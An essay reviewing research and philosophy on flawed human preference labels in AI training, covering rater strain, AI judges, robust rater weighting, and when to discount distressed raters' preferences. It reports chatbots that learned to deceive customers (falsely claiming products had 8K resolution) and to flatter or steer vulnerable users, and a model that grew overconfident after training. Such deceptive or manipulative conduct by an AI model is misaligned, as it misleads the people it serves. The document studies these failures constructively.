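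Economists face the same problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that we can't separate people's preferences from their beliefs by observing their behaviour unless we make further assumptions, but that knowing their goal helps. For example, if we know that a player who is serving wants to win the game, their choices reveal what they believe about their chances.

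Stronger assumptions about people allow stronger guarantees. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) obtains general guarantees when people choose better options more often according to a fixed formula, as in the Bradley-Terry model, but notes that people would need to know exactly how good each option is to follow the formula perfectly. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) finds that under some conditions, small errors in the model of human bias cause only small errors in inferring what people want, so a developer may not need a perfect account of how raters err. However, a bias that most raters share and the model leaves out entirely may not count as a small error.

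### When most raters are under strain

Suppose 70% of raters are under strain and choose the comforting answer 80% of the time, while rested raters choose it 40% of the time. These numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that strain has this effect. The table shows how often two raters would agree if each chose independently at these rates.

| | With a strained rater | With a rested rater | With the whole pool |
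|---|---|---|---|
| A strained rater agrees | 68% | 44% | 61% |
| A rested rater agrees | 44% | 52% | 46% |

The rested raters look like the unreliable ones. If the developer dropped the raters with the lowest agreement, the share of labels favouring comfort would rise from 68% to 80%. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk warn that quality control based on agreement would not remove this kind of bias.

The test set would then contain the same mistake, because developers usually test a reward model on labels they kept out of training, and here those labels come from the same raters. A model that always ranks the comforting answer first would match 68% of them. One that followed the rested raters' majority would match only 32% and seem faulty.

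Comparing labels from each rater's good and bad hours can help if strain comes and goes. In the formula above, a change in $b$ would change the rater's choices. But we still could not tell from the labels which hours reflect what the rater really wants, and raters who have been under strain since their first day have no rested labels to compare.

### When raters share a misunderstanding

Raters who misunderstand a criterion can be equally hard to find. Repeat tests can't reveal that someone reads "helpful" as "emotionally supportive" rather than "informative", so Ghafouri and colleagues suggest two other methods. Differential item functioning analysis compares people from different groups who rate most items alike, and looks for items on which the groups still differ. Cross-group factor analysis checks whether the same ratings correlate with each other in every group. Both methods require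 a record of who gave each rating and several items that measure the same quality.

These analyses compare raters with one another, so they show little if everyone has misunderstood "helpful" in the same way. To find such a misunderstanding, a developer can ask raters what they think the word means, as Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend. The developer could also write comparisons in which one answer is more informative and the other more supportive, and see which wins. Both methods require the developer to be clear about the intended meaning.

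### How a correct test set can still mislead

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a developer corrects one bias in a reward model, such as a preference for long answers. The correction may work, it may go too far, or training may start to exploit another misleading feature instead. The paper proves that no score on a fixed set of answers can always tell these outcomes apart, even if the scorer knows the true quality of every answer.

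This is because the trained policy writes answers unlike those in the test set. In the proof, four cases have identical test results and differ only in the model that training started from, yet their outcomes differ.

Lamparth and colleagues showed how this can happen by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a public reward model, with or without a penalty for length. At the highest penalty, average length fell from 204 tokens (words or word fragments) to 170, and accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change. But the model's stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%, while its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, both stayed close to their original levels.

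Testing the trained policy's own answers can reveal whether correcting a bias towards long answers has introduced one towards confident answers, provided the developer measures both length and confidence. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections, none of which had enough reported evidence to show that one bias had been removed without another replacing it. The developer also needs trustworthy judgements of the new answers, and raters who share an error could miss it in those answers too.

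### What outside information can add

If either Ines or her two colleagues are right every time, the developer could tell which side it is from a single answer known to be correct. If their mistakes depend on the subject, the developer needs known answers on each subject. The most useful outside source is one whose errors have different causes from the raters' errors.

| Source | Shared errors it can expose | Errors it can bring in |
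|---|---|---|
| Answers that software or a reference can check | False claims, faulty code, wrong calculations | Mistakes in the reference, neglect of anything it doesn't cover |
| Expert review | Mistakes that only a specialist would notice | The habits of a profession, the expert's own fatigue |
| Ratings given after the consequences are known | Liking for answers that promise too much | Luck, or mistakes in simulated consequences |
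| AI judges | Lapses caused by tiredness or haste | Biases about length and position, biases learned from people |
| Written principles | Labels that reward something the developer has ruled out | The writers' values, and the judge's reading of them |

Questions with checkable answers serve the same purpose as Shah and colleagues' tasks with known goals. If a developer knows the right answer and knows that the rater was trying to find it, any consistent mistake shows how the rater errs. But this only shows how raters err on checkable questions. A rater under strain might spot every wrong dose and still prefer the more comforting answer when both are accurate.

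Experts can judge some questions that software can't, but they cost much more. They help most when they work under different conditions from the raters. A doctor who reviews answers for the same vendor, to the same deadline, may skip the same paragraph as the raters. Experts also disagree with one another, as OpenAI's clinicians did on about a quarter of their judgements, so a single expert's verdict can't settle questions of tone.

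### Ratings after the consequences are known

People often rate advice before they know whether it was good. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested what happens when people rate it once they know. They trained chatbots to advise customers on purchases, restaurants and courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot could see the features of three products, but the customer had to ask about them. The outcome scored 0 if the customer bought nothing, −1 if the product lacked what they needed, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. For example, a customer who paid $1,250 when the cheapest suitable product cost $1,000 scored 0.8.

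When the chatbot learned from immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while the true outcome fell below zero. In one case, the chatbot said that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, though neither did. When the ratings came after a simulation of what the customer had bought, the chatbot said that no option was suitable. Outcomes became positive overall, and the gap between satisfaction and outcome narrowed.

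The simulation can be wrong, but Liang and colleagues point out that its mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer. It therefore doesn't reward the chatbot for inflating the customer's hopes, whereas immediate ratings do.

A language model played both the customer and the rater during training, so these results depend on how closely it resembles real people. Liang and colleagues also ran an online study in which people got better outcomes from the chatbot trained with hindsight and were more satisfied with it. This fits Sharma and colleagues' finding that Claude users gave low ratings to conversations that had led them to actions they later regretted.

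Shopping is a favourable case for hindsight because the buyer soon finds out whether the television is suitable. The effects of comforting someone instead of advising them might take months to appear and might depend on many other things in their life. Hindsight also corrects raters' false expectations rather than what they want, so a rater who still wants comfort after learning the outcome will still reward it.

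### AI judges and their biases

An AI judge doesn't get tired at the end of a shift, so if raters begin to disagree with it every evening, the developer has a reason to check the evening's labels. The comparison is less useful for biases that people have all day, because a judge trained on human labels may share them.

*Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026) lists several weaknesses of judges, including tendencies to follow majority opinion, defer to apparent experts, and respond to an answer's position or length. The tendency to follow the majority is a particular problem when a judge is meant to correct a mistaken majority.

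Even the examples in a judge's instructions can bias it. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a judge whose examples mostly showed acceptance accepted 82% of the items in one dataset and 83% in another, about 27 and 16 percentage points more than with comparable unskewed examples. An equal skew towards rejection left the judge close to the human consensus, so errors in the two directions wouldn't cancel out.

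A judge's biases can pass to the model it trains. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained the same small model five times with the same scoring guides, changing only the judge. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, the trained models scored between 0.296 and 0.339, compared with 0.257 before training. One of the five judges, GPT-4o-mini, also graded this test, so the scores might have favoured models that had learned its preferences. But the choice of judge also mattered on science questions with known answers, where accuracy ranged from 34.5% to 40.6%.

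The clearest inherited bias was toward long answers. With one judge, 97% of the trained model's answers reached a limit of 4,000 characters, up from 4% before training. With another judge, a length penalty fixed this without lowering the score. But in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment, a similar penalty produced an overconfident model, so shorter answers alone don't show that training rewards the right thing.

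Using several judges helps with the mistakes they don't share. When Liu, Harrington and colleagues averaged two judges, the trained model scored 0.307, between the judges' separate scores of 0.296 and 0.338. The score rose to 0.347 when they also excluded the roughly 5% of answers on which the judges disagreed most. But two judges that both favor long answers will agree about them, just as Maya and Tom do, so the filter will keep them. In the manipulation experiments by Williams and colleagues, a judge also let through much of the subtler steering.

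### Written principles

Written principles, such as those in Anthropic's constitutional AI, state what a developer wants without relying on raters' choices. If raters consistently prefer flattering answers, a principle that requires honesty gives the developer a reason to call that preference an error, even when every rater shares it.

In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, principles are normative assumptions that somebody has written down. They can still be wrong, but people outside the company can read and dispute them, which is much harder with an assumption inside a loss function.

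Principles also need interpretation. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, its public account of how its models should behave. According to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the guidance now rests on five values, including honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI also dropped much of its detailed guidance on style because it expects more capable models to use judgement in cases the instructions don't cover.

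Broad values can cover situations that nobody foresaw when writing rules, but they are harder to use as a check on labels. One reader may think care for a grieving user means comfort, and another may think it means practical help. An AI judge has to choose one reading, and may choose the one its training favoured. Raters who interpret "helpful" differently can also interpret "care" differently.

### When four raters in five are wrong

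*Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) proposes a way to recover the true reward when most raters are biased. In its model, each rating is the true reward plus the rater's bias and random noise. The system can occasionally look up a trusted value for an action, such as a fixed penalty for breaking a safety rule. It uses these values to decide which raters to trust, not to learn the task directly.

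All raters start with equal weight. Whenever the system looks up a trusted value $z$, it reduces the weight of each rater $m$ according to how far their rating $y_m$ was from it:

$$w_m \leftarrow w_m\, e^{-\eta|y_m - z|}$$

The number $\eta$ sets how quickly trust changes. The system then rescales the weights so they add up to one and trains on the weighted average of the ratings.

The guarantee requires every biased rater to be further from the trusted values, on average, than every truthful one, by at least some margin $\gamma$. After $t$ checks, the biased raters' total weight, as a multiple of the truthful raters' weight, is then at most about

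$$\frac{N_{\text{biased}}}{N_{\text{truthful}}}\, e^{-\eta\gamma t}$$

where $N$ is the number of raters in each group. With eight biased raters, two truthful ones, $\eta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 1$, the biased group starts with four times the truthful group's weight. After ten checks, it has less than 3% of it.

Raters might try to avoid detection by making their bias smaller. Ghasemi and Crowley prove that a rater whose bias is more than twice the typical error of the trusted values will lose influence. Raters with smaller biases can keep their influence, and policy optimization may still amplify those biases.

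The first test was a simulated grid with a goal, a lava trap and some worthless candy. Eight in ten raters praised the candy and scored the lava at −1 instead of −50. Agents that used the average or the median rating went for the candy. Ghasemi and Crowley's method identified the biased raters from their lava scores, then ignored their praise for the candy as well. This worked because the same people were wrong about both. The method would have missed raters who were honest about the lava and biased only about the candy.

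In the second test, a simulated robot had to hop forwards while 80% of raters penalised movement. The method recovered fast hopping, but the settings list the true reward as the trusted value, whereas elsewhere the paper describes a simpler check on whether the robot was making progress. Having the true reward makes it much easier to find the honest raters than it would be in practice.

The third test was a repeated choice among ten options. Dawid-Skene worked well when 20% of raters were biased, did somewhat worse at 40% and failed at 60%. The new method still worked at 80%, but recovered nothing when every rater was biased. Ghasemi and Crowley present this as a safe failure in which all the raters' weights fall to zero, but the algorithm rescales the weights to add up to one, so they can't all be zero.

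These tests involved no people or language models, but they show that a truthful minority can outweigh a biased majority if the developer has trusted answers to questions on which the two groups differ. For preference labels, those answers would have to cover the comparisons on which raters share an error. A developer can easily check whether raters notice a wrong dose, but has no trusted answer on whether to comfort or advise someone who is grieving until somebody decides what a good reply should do.

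## When is it right to discount a person's preference?

A developer has good reason to discount a preference label that the rater would take back, for instance because they pressed the wrong button or overlooked a dangerous dose. The justification is much weaker if the only evidence is that the rater was upset or disagreed with other people. The decision is hardest when a person's condition changes what they want.

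### What someone would want with a clear head

In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1982), the economist John Harsanyi distinguishes between manifest and true preferences. A person's manifest preferences are the ones their behaviour shows, including any based on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. Their true preferences are the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in the state of mind best suited to rational choice. Harsanyi argues that only true preferences should count when we work out what is best for society.

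A preference label records a rater's manifest preference, which can differ from their true preference because they didn't know a fact, didn't think carefully, or were in no state to choose.

Harsanyi also holds that only a person's own wants determine what is good for them. Something they want can be bad for them only if it conflicts with what they want at a deeper level. A developer who followed this rule couldn't overrule a rater merely for having sentimental tastes. But Harsanyi excludes preferences based on malice, envy or sadism, even when they are true preferences. He argues that our duties to other people come from goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help them hurt another.

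In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), Harsanyi gives the example of Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for the wrong medicine. If Ron knew the medical facts, he would ask for the right one, so that is his informed preference. Addiction is harder because an addict may already know the facts. Harsanyi relies on the person's own considered judgement, so an addict who seriously tries to quit really prefers to quit. A dying patient may decide to keep taking strong painkillers, while Freud refused them in his last illness because he wanted to think clearly.

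People in the same condition can have different informed preferences, so knowing that a rater is in distress doesn't reveal what that rater would want on reflection. Harsanyi's later definition of an informed preference mentions only information and its full use, not the person's state of mind. Under that definition, a grieving rater who has understood both answers and still wants comfort may already be expressing an informed preference.

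### Laundering preferences

In *Laundering preferences*, the political theorist Robert Goodin (2010) looks within a person's own preferences for reasons to ignore some of them. One reason is that choices can misrepresent what people want. In *Liberalism and the best-judge principle*, Goodin argues that a smoker's failed attempts to quit are better evidence of their deeper preference than their choice to smoke another cigarette.

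People also have preferences about their preferences. The smoker may wish not to want cigarettes, and someone with a bad temper may wish not to enjoy replies that make them angrier. Sometimes these wishes are only implied. Goodin borrows the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's example of a driver who won't wear a seat belt, even though their plans in life depend on staying healthy.

Goodin distinguishes between input filters, which keep certain preferences out of the count, and output filters, which rule out certain results however many people want them. Deleting labels is an input filter, while a rule that a chatbot must never encourage self-harm, whatever raters like, is an output filter. Goodin prefers input filters for degrading preferences, because a government that counts a wish to humiliate people disrespects them even if it never acts on the wish.

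Ignoring a preference for someone's own good is paternalistic. Goodin thinks this kind of paternalism is milder because the justification comes from the person's own preferences, and because the policy-maker only disregards a demand instead of forcing the person to do anything. Elections also provide a check afterwards, since people will eventually be grateful if officials have judged correctly and can vote them out if they haven't.

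### Preferences adapted to hardship

Even a calm and stable preference may reflect what a person has learned to live without. In *Sour grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discusses the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If only the fox's preferences count, keeping the grapes from it does no harm. Elster asks why such preferences should guide social choices when they result from a lack of options.

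Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* argues that many preferences shaped by limited options are fully rational and worth pursuing. Someone who can't afford a therapist and comes to value talking to a chatbot may be making good use of what is available.

In *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, Begon examines how outsiders often refuse to believe disabled people, who report levels of well-being no worse than other people's, and sometimes better. Disabled people's experience gives them knowledge that others lack, but it may also have led them to adapt to unfair conditions. Dismissing what they say can itself be an injustice, but accepting all of it at face value can leave mistreatment in place because nobody complains.

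Begon argues that the reliability of a preference depends on what we use it for. A person's preferences may be a good guide to their own well-being but a poor guide to what society owes them. By the same reasoning, a lonely user's label in preference data could be good evidence of which reply comforts them but poor evidence of how much human help they should have.

### Who decides what someone really wants?

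Nobody can observe a true preference. Harsanyi calls informed preferences theoretical constructs and admits that we often lack reliable information about what people truly prefer. Choices alone can't separate a person's wants from their errors, so a developer has to estimate the true preference using its own assumptions.

Whoever makes that estimate gains power over the person. A company could decide that angry users were in no state to judge its product, or that users who enjoyed a profitable feature were thinking clearly. Goodin wants institutions to give officials enough freedom to override mistaken demands, but not so much that they can ignore citizens. Elections help maintain that balance for governments, but raters can't vote out a developer and usually can't find out that it discarded their labels.

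Discarding a rater's labels also has wider effects than ignoring one person's demand. The rater can still say what they like, but the developer may train a model for millions of people without taking that rater's view into account. Under a fair procedure, the developer would at least publish the rule for discounting labels, record how often it uses the rule, and let outsiders check whose labels it removes.

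### Keeping the disagreement

Xu, Santosh and Plank argue that developers should preserve disagreement for its own sake, because it reflects the variety of human values. They would still correct labels that people gave for invalid reasons, such as carelessness or a misunderstood instruction. When a system has to give a single answer, they suggest following the example of courts, which issue a binding majority decision but also publish the dissenting opinions.

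They also propose measuring minority regret, which is how much worse a shared model serves a group than a model trained for that group would. Suppose people in crisis would rate replies from a model trained for them 8 out of 10 and replies from the shared model 5, a regret of 3 points. If they are 1% of users, the loss lowers the average rating by only 0.03 points, so a developer who watched the average would probably miss it.

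*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that lets a developer choose openly whose judgements count. The system learns to predict how each person in a dataset would label a new example. The developer then specifies a jury, such as six men and six women with a certain mix of backgrounds. The system repeatedly draws matching people from the dataset, predicts their votes and combines the votes into a verdict. It can also find the smallest change in the jury that would reverse the verdict.

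Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose juries for detecting toxic comments. Compared with the raters in the original dataset, the juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white people and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people. The juries changed 14% of the classifications. The system predicted individual jurors' ratings with an average error of 0.62 points, against 1.05 for a standard model trained on combined labels.

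The 14% shows that it matters whose labels count, but not that the new classifications were better. Someone still has to choose the jury, though other people can now see and dispute the choice. For conversations about a crisis, a developer might include clinicians and people who have been through one. But the system describes people by lasting characteristics such as gender or politics, so it would need extra information to treat the labels someone gave on a terrible night differently from their other labels.

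Ghafouri and colleagues object that methods for preserving disagreement assume the labels express preferences. They would use these methods to represent genuine preferences, exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, interpret preferences formed on the spot with caution, and respond to measurement artifacts by fixing the task or screening raters. This division is sensible, but sorting the labels takes judgement, and mistakes can skew the results. The less consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the rest, so excluding them would raise the average harm score.

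### Are preferences the right target?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects the idea that a chatbot should aim to satisfy preferences. It argues that a chatbot should meet the standards of its role, which for a general chatbot means being a good assistant, and that the people the chatbot affects should negotiate and agree on those standards. Preferences then serve as information about what a good assistant would do.

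Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think much preference training already works this way. Developers usually ask paid raters which answer is more helpful or less harmful, rather than which one they would personally enjoy. These questions can have different answers. For example, they imagine a survey in which most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories. The users may be right about what they would enjoy, but that doesn't settle whether the chatbot should reproduce the stories.

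Idealised preferences can't solve every problem. When someone learns a new fact and comes to want something different, we can reasonably call the new preference better informed. But preferences also change through habit, deliberate effort or an addictive environment, and then neither the old preference nor the new one is necessarily better informed. If a user has grown attached to a chatbot over six months, asking what they would want with more information may not determine whether to respect the attachment.

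Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a good assistant as one that admits uncertainty about what a person wants, doesn't pretend to know the best answer to a hard choice, and respects values that may matter more to the person than their immediate request. It also considers other people, so it might try to calm an angry user who wants to hurt someone.

Under this approach, a developer needs to know whether a doubtful label is good evidence about what good assistance is, rather than whether it reflects the rater's true preference. A rater may sincerely prefer flattery, but that preference is poor evidence about good assistance. Another rater may be too distressed to think clearly and still be right that a reply was cold. However, the dispute over true preferences then becomes a dispute over the standards for good assistance. People who disagree about whether to comfort or advise someone will also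 disagree about what a good assistant does.

### How the law judges capacity

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* sets out the rules that courts, doctors and carers in England and Wales use to decide when someone can't make a choice for themselves. It presumes that people can. Anyone who claims that a person can't must show that this is more likely than not, and that the cause is an impairment or disturbance, even a temporary one, of the person's mind or brain.

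The test is about how the person decides. A person lacks capacity if they can't understand the relevant information, retain it long enough to choose, weigh it, or communicate a decision. That information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of each option. The table shows what the Act's main rules would imply if a developer applied them to a label that some method had flagged.

| Rule in the Act | What it would mean for a flagged label |
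|---|---|
| Presume capacity | The label counts unless the developer has evidence against it |
| Judge one decision at one time | Doubts about one label don't extend to the rater's other work |
| Don't infer incapacity from an unwise choice | Disagreeing with the majority isn't enough |
| Help the person decide before concluding that they can't | Offer a break, a clearer question or a second look |
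| Consider whether capacity will return | Ask again later if the decision can wait |
| Consider the person's wishes even if they lack capacity | Keep a record of what they chose |
| Look for a less restrictive way to achieve the purpose | Try milder steps before deleting the label |

These rules would exclude several common shortcuts, such as reliability scores, which reduce the weight of everything a rater does, and committees of reward models, which flag unusual choices as suspect. Neither method shows that the rater was unable to make a particular choice at the time.

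Detectors of strain would usually fail to show incapacity as well. About 70% of the warnings in the earlier example were wrong, so a warning alone wouldn't meet the Act's standard of more likely than not. Even when a warning is right, being under strain is far from being unable to decide. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* list dementia, brain damage and toxic confusion as possible causes of incapacity, and ordinary tiredness is much milder than any of these.

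A developer could adapt the test of understanding and weighing for a sample of flagged labels by asking the rater what each answer recommends and what might happen if someone followed it. A rater who can explain both and still prefers the warmer answer passes, even if the developer would have chosen differently.

The law differs from Harsanyi once someone lacks capacity. According to the notes, a carer should then decide what is objectively in the person's best interests, not simply what the person would have wanted. The person's past and present wishes count, but no factor automatically outweighs the others.

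The Act is also an imperfect model because it mainly protects people's control over their own lives, while a label affects how a chatbot treats strangers. Having a label ignored harms a rater much less than losing the right to refuse surgery, so a developer might need less evidence to ignore one. For the same reason, a developer who respects a person's choice in their own conversation doesn't have to train the chatbot to follow it in everyone else's.

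### A person in crisis

Suppose someone writes to a chatbot late at night that they can't cope any more. It offers two replies, a warm one that invites them to keep talking and a brief one that refers them to a crisis line. Neither contains a mistake or encourages harm, and the person prefers the warm one.

Despair can distort a person's preference by making them underestimate the chance that anything will help. A long conversation may also feel better than a referral at the time, while delaying the help they need. On Harsanyi's view, they might have preferred the referral if they had been thinking more clearly.

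But they know things that a calm rater doesn't, such as how the short reply felt to someone in their position and whether it made them want to close the app. They may have called a crisis line before and waited an hour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that the people most affected by a harm are often better informed about it. The person might also have adapted their preference because they no longer expect help from anyone, which would be a reason to improve the help available to them as well as the reply.

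Begon's approach suggests using the label only for some purposes. It is strong evidence about tone but weak evidence about whether a referral would work. The person's earlier wishes could also help. If they had written on a better day that they wanted the chatbot to urge them to call their sister, that would be an explicit preference of the kind Goodin describes. Under the Act, carers must likewise consider written statements people made while they had capacity.

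### Four options for the label

A developer could delete the label, give it less weight, ask the person again later, or use it only to train replies to similar users. Suppose 100 labels on this comparison come from people in crisis, 80% of whom choose the warm reply, and 900 come from calm raters, 40% of whom choose it. Suppose also that 60 of the 100 people in crisis answer when asked again, and 60% of those still choose the warm reply. The table shows what the ideal policy would learn from these invented numbers under each option, if $\tau$ is 0.1 and the starting model was equally likely to write either reply.

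| Treatment of the crisis labels | Share choosing warmth | Policy's odds |
|---|---|---|
| Count them fully | 44% | 11 to 1 for the referral |
| Give them half weight | 42% | 24 to 1 for the referral |
| Replace them with later answers | 41% | 34 to 1 for the referral |
| Delete them | 40% | 58 to 1 for the referral |
| Use them only for similar users | 80% for those users | About a million to 1 for warmth |

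It is right to delete labels that people gave by mistake or without reading the answers, because those labels don't reflect what they prefer. In this case, deleting the labels would leave the decision entirely to people who aren't in crisis.

Giving half weight to labels from people in crisis discounts their knowledge about tone as much as their possible misjudgement about help. It also makes little practical difference here, because the calm raters outvote them even when every label has full weight.

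Asking again later follows most closely from Harsanyi's definition and the Act. It also provides something like Goodin's check, because people can say whether they are glad of the reply they got. But the people who were harmed most are the least likely to answer, and those who do answer may have forgotten how the referral felt. The developer also needs permission to contact people, and should take care not to distress them by bringing up a painful episode just to get a label.

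Using the labels only for similar users respects the difference between the groups, but it is the riskiest option. Optimization turns a preference of four in five into near certainty, so the ideal policy would almost never refer these users to help. Williams and colleagues' models similarly learned to treat vulnerable users differently. The developer would also have to infer who is in crisis, which would cause false alarms and reduce privacy. For paid raters in the European Union, making that inference could conflict with the limits on monitoring workers' emotions.

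All four options are limited to the original choice between warmth and a referral. The label shows only which of the two replies the person preferred, and they might have liked a third even more if it was warm and also helped them reach someone. A developer could use an output filter to require an offer of help in such conversations, then ask people which of several replies that pass the filter they prefer. Labels from people who have been in crisis could then count fully, because they would affect only how the chatbot offers help, not whether it does.
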